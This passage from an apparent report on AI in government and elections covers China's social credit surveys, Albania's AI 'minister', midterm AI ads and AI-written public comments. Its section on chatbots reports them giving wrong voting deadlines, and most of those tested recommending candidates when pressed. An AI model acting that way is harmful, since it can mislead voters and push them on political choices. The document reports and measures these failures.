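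Some respondents may also have hidden their doubts. Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people do this. They show one random group three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.4, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has revealed their own answer. Using this method, Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) found in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* that direct questions overstated support for the Chinese regime by about 25 percentage points.

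Subtracting 25 points from Kostka's 80% would probably overcorrect, since a question about social credit is less dangerous than one about the regime, but even then a majority would still approve. The experiment by Xu and colleagues also suggests that people were not just reciting approved answers, because recited answers would not have changed when they learned about repression. Reading about repression may have made some students more afraid to criticise the system, in which case the true fall in support was larger than 12%.

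This approval is neither unanimous nor unconditional. In *How Chinese Citizens See Social Credit*, Liu found that members of the ruling Communist Party were slightly more opposed to the harshest measures than other people, perhaps because the party watches them more closely. In *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts*, Kostka (2023) found a small but significant group in China who doubted social credit, facial recognition and contact-tracing apps.

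All these surveys measure what people think of the system. To find out whether it achieved its purpose, researchers would have to compare trust and cooperation between strangers in pilot cities and in similar cities without a pilot, before and after the pilots began. Even a rise in trust would be hard to interpret in a city where people risked a low score by complaining.

### Albania's AI "minister"

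In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included Diella, an AI avatar dressed in traditional costume. Diella had begun that January as a chatbot on the government's website. Rama promised that it would make public tenders, in which firms bid for government contracts, "100% incorruptible". The proposal appealed to people's distrust of officials, because software cannot take bribes or favour relatives.

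Diella has never held a minister's powers. A decree made Rama responsible for the "virtual ministry", according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. In February 2026, Diella was technically still a chatbot, according to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026). Rama also introduced a new purchasing system in 2026, in which Diella is to collect bidders' details from more than 40 public registers and help assess offers. According to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, Diella is still being prepared for this work, and humans will still make the decisions.

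Prosecutors have accused senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) notes that the contract for Diella was not among the suspect tenders and that nobody had yet been indicted. But if the allegations are true, senior officials at the agency building a tool against corruption were corrupt. Whoever writes a tender's technical requirements can tailor them so that only one firm qualifies, and an algorithm that applied them correctly would then choose that firm.

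Diella also started at a political disadvantage. Opposition members banged on their desks when Rama presented the cabinet, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The actor Anila Bisha has sued the government for €1 million, alleging that it used her face and voice for the minister when she had agreed only to their use for the chatbot. The government rejects the claim. Mark Marku, a media scholar whom Shehu interviewed, thinks the corruption allegations will inevitably damage Diella's credibility.

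Rama's own figures suggest that ordinary reforms can do much to reduce corruption in public procurement. Contracts negotiated without competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025, before Diella did more than answer questions on a website. But a tender can attract several bidders and still be rigged, so these figures are an incomplete measure of corruption.

### Systems that did their job

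When government AI causes a scandal, the record can include royal commissions, hearings, leaked emails and court judgments, while a system that works leaves little more than an annual report. The best-documented cases are therefore mostly failures, and they cannot show how often government AI fails.

One successful system shared a feature with the Dutch model. In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened its borders with too few COVID-19 tests for all its visitors. *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (Bastani et al., 2021) describes how a system called Eva chose which travellers to test, using information such as their age, their sex and the country they were coming from. Each day's test results updated the next day's choices. Eva found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have.

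Eva, like the Dutch model, singled people out partly by where they came from. But a healthy traveller it picked lost a few minutes to a swab test, which then showed whether the suspicion was right. Dutch officials imposed the penalty first and made parents prove the suspicion was wrong. Bastani and colleagues measured infections, not trust, so their study cannot show what travellers thought of Eva. It does show that a government can use risk scores without ruining the people it wrongly suspects.

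Amsterdam has tried to keep public confidence by being willing to abandon a system. After the benefits scandal, the city built a model to flag welfare applications for investigation, leaving out nationality and testing for bias. According to an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw (2025), an early version wrongly flagged migrants too often. The developers corrected this, but in a 2023 trial on real applications the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women too often instead. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. A council of benefit recipients that advises the city on welfare policy had opposed the project from the start. Amsterdam dropped the model before general use and returned to caseworkers, whose biases the city had hoped to reduce.

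## AI in elections and public consultation

AI's effect on an election is hard to measure because nobody can rerun the election without it, whereas Amsterdam could test its model on real applications and drop it when it did badly. Election records can show that a campaign used AI, and often how much it spent or how many people it reached, but they seldom show whether anybody voted differently or trusted the result less. Campaigns spent heavily on advertisements made with AI in the American midterm elections of November 2026, but the amount spent is weak evidence of the advertisements' effect.

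### Two early scares

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received an automated phone call in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats to save their votes for November. The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with AI. AI supplied only the voice, which a good impressionist could have imitated. Automated calls and false caller IDs are decades old. Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, still won easily on write-in votes.

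It is unclear how much AI influenced Romania's annulled presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, won the first round in November 2024 with 23% of the vote. Less than two weeks later, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared campaign money and the opaque use of digital technology and AI. But the intelligence files the president declassified mostly described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers. TikTok's recommendation algorithm, a kind of AI, spread their videos, but there was little evidence that AI-generated content had won Georgescu many votes. The annulment also gave his two million voters a reason to distrust the courts, whether or not AI had influenced any of them.

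### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track American political advertising, kept a running count of ads made at least partly with AI. It searched for ads that carried an AI label, followed up news reports and had staff look for AI visuals (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). The table combines that release with an earlier one, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and with the October figures from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

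| Count in 2026 | Ads found | Spending | Share from Republican or conservative sponsors | Share without an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | About $20 million | 70% | 52% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | More than 70% |

After the election, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the final total was more than 3,000 times the spending in 2024. That multiple is very sensitive to undercounting in 2024, when the Wesleyan researchers found less than $50,000 of such spending. If they missed $1 million that year, the increase would be less than 200-fold. Some of the measured growth during 2026 may also come from journalists and researchers getting better at spotting AI.

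The $187 million was also spent mostly on airtime and online placement, which cost the same whether a camera crew or a computer made the video. Total advertising for the midterms had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so ads known to contain AI made up less than 3% of that spending. The true share is higher by an unknown amount, because nobody can count AI-made scenes that pass for ordinary film, and the project did not set out to cover private messages or anonymous social media accounts.

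### One party's tool, for now

Republicans paid for most of the AI advertising. In September, Republican candidates and their allies accounted for 83% of the spending that the Wesleyan Media Project had identified, and pro-Democratic sponsors for 14%. Deck reports that Republicans' final share of the ads was 90%. That is a surprisingly large increase from 81% in October, since it would take about 200 new ads, all Republican, to reach 90%. The final count may have used a different definition, or the 90% may refer to spending, of which Republicans already accounted for 88% in October.

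Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that campaigns are slow to adopt new technology because they worry about how their own supporters will react. Republican leaders have praised AI, so their voters are less likely to object to it in an advertisement. If Ridout is right, the imbalance could shrink as Democratic campaigns see their rivals use AI without a backlash, or as Republican voters turn against AI.

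The imbalance in AI ads matters for Kunievsky's model of leaders who shape opinion, because his results weaken if both sides can persuade equally cheaply and cancel each other out. One party's greater use of AI ads in the midterms does not mean that it persuaded more voters, since a Democratic candidate can answer an AI-made ad with a filmed one. A better test would compare what each party pays to change one vote, which total spending does not show.

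The more immediate danger to cohesion may be that rules on AI ads become a partisan issue. When one party runs at least four-fifths of the known AI ads, any new restriction will fall mainly on that party. Its supporters could easily see a labelling law as an attack on their candidates, even if it applies equally to everyone.

### Stock footage and invented speeches

The published totals combine spending on very different uses of AI, so it would be wrong to describe the $187 million as spending on deepfakes. In some ads, AI merely replaced stock footage, such as a shot of two people shaking hands. This deceives nobody about anything that matters, since the campaign would otherwise have hired actors for the same shot. In other ads, AI made an opponent appear to say things they had not said.

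Some of the most prominent fabrications came from the Texas Senate race between the Democrat James Talarico and the Republican Ken Paxton. One Paxton ad showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Another ad, from a conservative group and viewed millions of times, showed the fake Talarico singing about transgender children while dressed like Julie Andrews in *The Sound of Music* (Tuquero, 2026, *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*).

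Few viewers can have believed that Talarico recorded the song, but the ad could still do harm, because a viewer who knows the singing is fake may conclude that the lyrics describe his policies. Ridout makes a similar point about AI ads in general. A cartoon can also mislead viewers about a candidate's policies, but an invented speech in the candidate's own voice makes it harder for them to tell which words the candidate said. Talarico also had to spend part of his campaign denying statements he had never made.

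### Labels that most ads lacked

More than 70% of the AI ads found by October carried no notice that AI was used to make them. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers searched for labels, which makes labelled ads easier to find. Campaigns also appear to have spent more on unlabelled ads, an average of about $550,000 each compared with about $350,000 for labelled ads, based on the Wesleyan Media Project's September figures.

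Many of these campaigns probably broke no law. No federal rule requires a label. More than 30 states had passed laws covering AI-generated media in political ads by June 2026, but the most common kind requires a notice only on deepfakes, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). An AI-generated handshake in an ad may need no label anywhere. People also tend to trust someone less after learning that they used AI, so a campaign that labels its ads voluntarily gives its rivals an advantage.

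Enforcement can also come too late to affect an election. The Oregon public broadcaster OPB (2026) reported in July that state officials were investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood had broken a two-year-old disclosure law with a series of AI videos. Lockwood had already lost the Republican primary for a seat in Congress, but if he had won, a penalty in July would not have changed the result.

### From spending to votes

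An ad costs the same whether it persuades viewers or reaches people who have already decided, so ad spending does not measure persuasion. The experiments in which chatbots persuaded people do not show how persuasive AI-made video ads are either. Those chatbots answered each participant's objections with dozens of facts, whereas an AI-made video is a short message that is the same for every viewer. Unless AI makes the video more convincing than a filmed one, its effect should be about the size of an ordinary ad's.

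Two weeks after the midterms, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still listed AI's effectiveness among the fundamental open questions. A campaign could test this by making two versions of the same ad, one filmed and one AI-generated, and showing them in randomly chosen areas. Comparing vote shares between those areas would measure persuasion, and a survey afterwards could measure whether people trusted the count. Without such a comparison, a candidate who won after running many AI ads may have won for other reasons.

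Campaigns have also begun to use AI in ways closer to the persuasion experiments. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* describes bots that sound like a candidate and hold personal conversations by text with thousands of potential voters at once. The bots also record what each voter wants, which the campaign can use in later messages. Outside researchers can record television ads, but only the campaign and the voter see a text conversation, so a misleading one could go uncounted and unanswered by the other side.

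### Chatbots as a source of voting information

By October, only 8% of American adults had deliberately asked a chatbot about the midterms, according to a Pew Research Center survey that Bode and Groome cite. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% of registered voters said in May that they planned to seek political information from chatbots, but the two surveys covered different groups and asked different questions. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily (Pew Research Center, 2026), so most regular users seem not to have asked about the election.

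Many more people may have read an AI answer without seeking one. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that 60% of American adults say they read the AI summaries above their search results. Bode and Groome report that Jonathan Nagler of New York University found, in two collections of chatbot queries, that people who ask about politics mostly want facts, such as the date of the election, and much less often want advice on whom to vote for.

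In the largest test of the season described here, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned researchers to ask seven AI services questions worded exactly like popular Google searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises more than 150,000 answers on 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

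Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). A voter who relied on those dates could have registered too late.

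OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on Claude's website, which weakens that defence. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers. NPR also tested five chatbots itself, and four listed candidates to vote for when its reporters pressed them.

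If each of the 8% of adults who consulted a chatbot had asked one question about how to vote, and the answers had been as bad as the test average, about 0.5% of adults would have received an answer that could mislead them. The share actually misled was probably lower, because some people would have checked elsewhere or asked about something else, and because ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, did better than Claude and Copilot. Still, misleading 0.5% of adults could matter in a close race if most of those misled supported the same side.

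The seven services refused to answer, returned an error message or gave no answer for 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A separate audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University also found lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese. People who already feel neglected by institutions may see such failures as further evidence of neglect, though neither audit measured their trust.

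### Why audits disagree

Other audits found widely varying error rates. Greene found that most answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate 92% to 95% of the time. States United found factual errors in 7% to 8% of answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in autumn 2025, and none in early 2026. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found error rates as high as 48%.

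Part of the disagreement may come from the length of the answers. If a guide contains 20 facts, each with a 97% chance of being right, 46% of guides will contain at least one error. A one-line answer from an equally accurate chatbot would be wrong 3% of the time. The audits also covered different services, states and months, and a chatbot that gave the right deadline in February may repeat it in October after the law has changed.

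An answer can also be accurate but inadequate. In the States United study, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and it mentioned a state's official election website in only 39.4% of all answers. During the study, Google began replacing its written summaries of election questions with lists of links. This reduces the risk of a false statement but leaves voters to work out which link to trust.

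Chatbots that make errors about deadlines may still inform people accurately about political issues. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 2,858 people in the UK, some of whom researched political topics with a chatbot while others searched the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount, across several models and sets of instructions. In a related survey, 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election.

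This is reassuring about people who look for information, because their realistic alternative to a chatbot is usually a search engine, which also returns mistakes. A chatbot set up by a campaign to win votes is less reassuring, since the most persuasive settings in the British experiments also produced the most false claims. Answers may also depend on who is asking. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a team including Adam Berinsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has been studying such differences, but considers it too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

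### Alarm about AI

In a March 2026 Marist University poll, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Most of the year's known AI ads had not yet appeared, so much of this fear must have come from news coverage and warnings rather than from ads people had seen.

Fear of deepfakes could itself lower trust in elections. In an experiment by Ternovski and colleagues, people who learned about deepfakes became more likely to doubt real videos, and a voter who expects fakes everywhere may doubt a genuine video of officials counting ballots. Ridout worries that some voters will decide to believe nothing. Bode and Groome report that election officials regard trust as their most valuable asset and fear that AI-generated content, which they cannot control, will undermine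 it. But an official who warns the public about fakes risks adding to the doubt, so a notice that also explains where to find the real result is probably safer than a general warning.

Polls taken before and after an election cannot easily isolate this effect. Supporters of the losing side usually trust the count less, whatever technology the campaigns used. If trust fell by 5 points after the midterms, the election result, the AI ads and the news stories about those ads could each have contributed. Researchers could separate the effect of the ads from that of the news stories by showing some people the ads, others only the stories and a third group neither, then asking all of them whether they trusted the count.

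### Letters that cost nothing to write

Between elections, officials learn what people want partly from letters and from public comments on proposed rules. Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *How AI Threatens Democracy*, note that letters help legislators gauge the views of the people who care most about an issue. AI ghostwriting makes letters a less reliable guide to those views. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this problem congested bureaucracy.

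Officials cannot correct for AI-written comments simply by giving every comment less weight. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 genuine comments on a proposed rule, 600 of them opposed. A lobby group then sends 4,000 AI-written comments against the rule, each worded differently. Opposition rises from 60% to 92% of all comments, and giving every comment less weight leaves that share unchanged.

| How the agency counts | Total weight | Weight of genuine comments | Apparent opposition |
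|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine comments only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60% |
| All comments in full | 5,000 | 1,000 | 92% |
| Every comment at one-fifth | 1,000 | 200 | 92% |

Discounting brings the total back to 1,000, but the opposition still looks overwhelming and the people who really wrote have lost four-fifths of their influence. If the officials ignore all the comments instead, neither the lobby group nor anyone else gains anything. Either way, a citizen who wrote a careful letter has good reason to feel that nobody listened.

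To test whether legislators would notice machine-written emails, Kreps and Kriner sent about 35,000 emails on six issues to more than 7,000 American state legislators in 2020. People wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote the rest. On three issues, the legislators answered both kinds at statistically indistinguishable rates. On the other three, their response rate to the AI-written emails was only about 2 percentage points lower.

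A reply does not show that the letter influenced a vote, and many offices have an assistant write replies or use a standard template. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, so the legislators' staff had little reason to suspect that AI had written the letters. Models have since become better writers, but staff have also become more suspicious. Repeating the experiment now, and reminding some offices beforehand that AI can write letters, would show whether the reminder reduces replies to genuine letters.

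Public consultations can be flooded with fake comments without AI, but AI makes the fakes harder to detect. When the Federal Communications Commission consulted on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many repeated the same few sentences, which made them fairly easy to detect. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to submit 1,001 differently worded comments on a health insurance proposal in Idaho. They made up more than half of all comments received, and the people Weiss tested could not tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew the comments.

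A 2025 campaign in California shows how hard it is to separate AI's role from ordinary lobbying. The Los Angeles area's air quality regulator received more than 20,000 emails opposing its plan to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. The emails came through a lobbying platform that advertised its use of AI. When the regulator's staff contacted a handful of the supposed senders, several said they had not written to the regulator. The board narrowly rejected the plan. But the gas industry and many local residents also opposed it, so the emails may not have affected the outcome. The platform's advertising also does not establish how much of the text AI wrote.

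Agencies have better options than counting comments. They can contact a random sample of senders to check that they exist and agree with what they supposedly wrote, survey a representative sample of the public to learn how many people hold each view, and read the comments for facts and arguments they had missed. An argument is equally good whoever wrote it. AI can help people who struggle with official language explain a real problem clearly, and an agency that rejected every comment with signs of AI would reject theirs too.

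### Cheaper referendums

In some countries and American states, citizens can put a proposed law to a popular vote by collecting enough signatures. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) argues that AI will make such votes cheaper and more frequent by drafting the laws, finding likely supporters and tailoring appeals to them. Altman's research describes citizen-initiated votes as "safety valves" that let people act on a grievance when their representatives will not. The fear is that AI will speed up these votes so much that voters no longer have time to deliberate.

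Altman illustrates this with an invented European country in 2029, where AI helps a campaign exploit anxiety about immigration, collect signatures within days and win a vote for mass deportation with 58% support. Violent protests follow. AI already partly has the abilities in this scenario, but nobody has observed the effects, above all that thousands of artificial personas would drown out the opposition. Altman's real examples are also open to question. A faked recording circulated days before Slovakia's 2023 election, but nobody has shown that it changed the result, and the 2016 Brexit vote took place long before today's text generators existed.

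Signatures are harder to fake than comments because officials can check them against the electoral register. AI can help a campaign find 100,000 supporters, but each of them still has to sign. A state worried about hasty votes could therefore keep its signature threshold and lengthen the period between qualification and voting to give opponents time to respond. Raising the threshold would be worse because it would mainly hurt volunteer groups that cannot afford AI software. Altman instead proposes watermarks on AI content, independent audits, and AI platforms run in the public interest, to help citizens deliberate before they vote.
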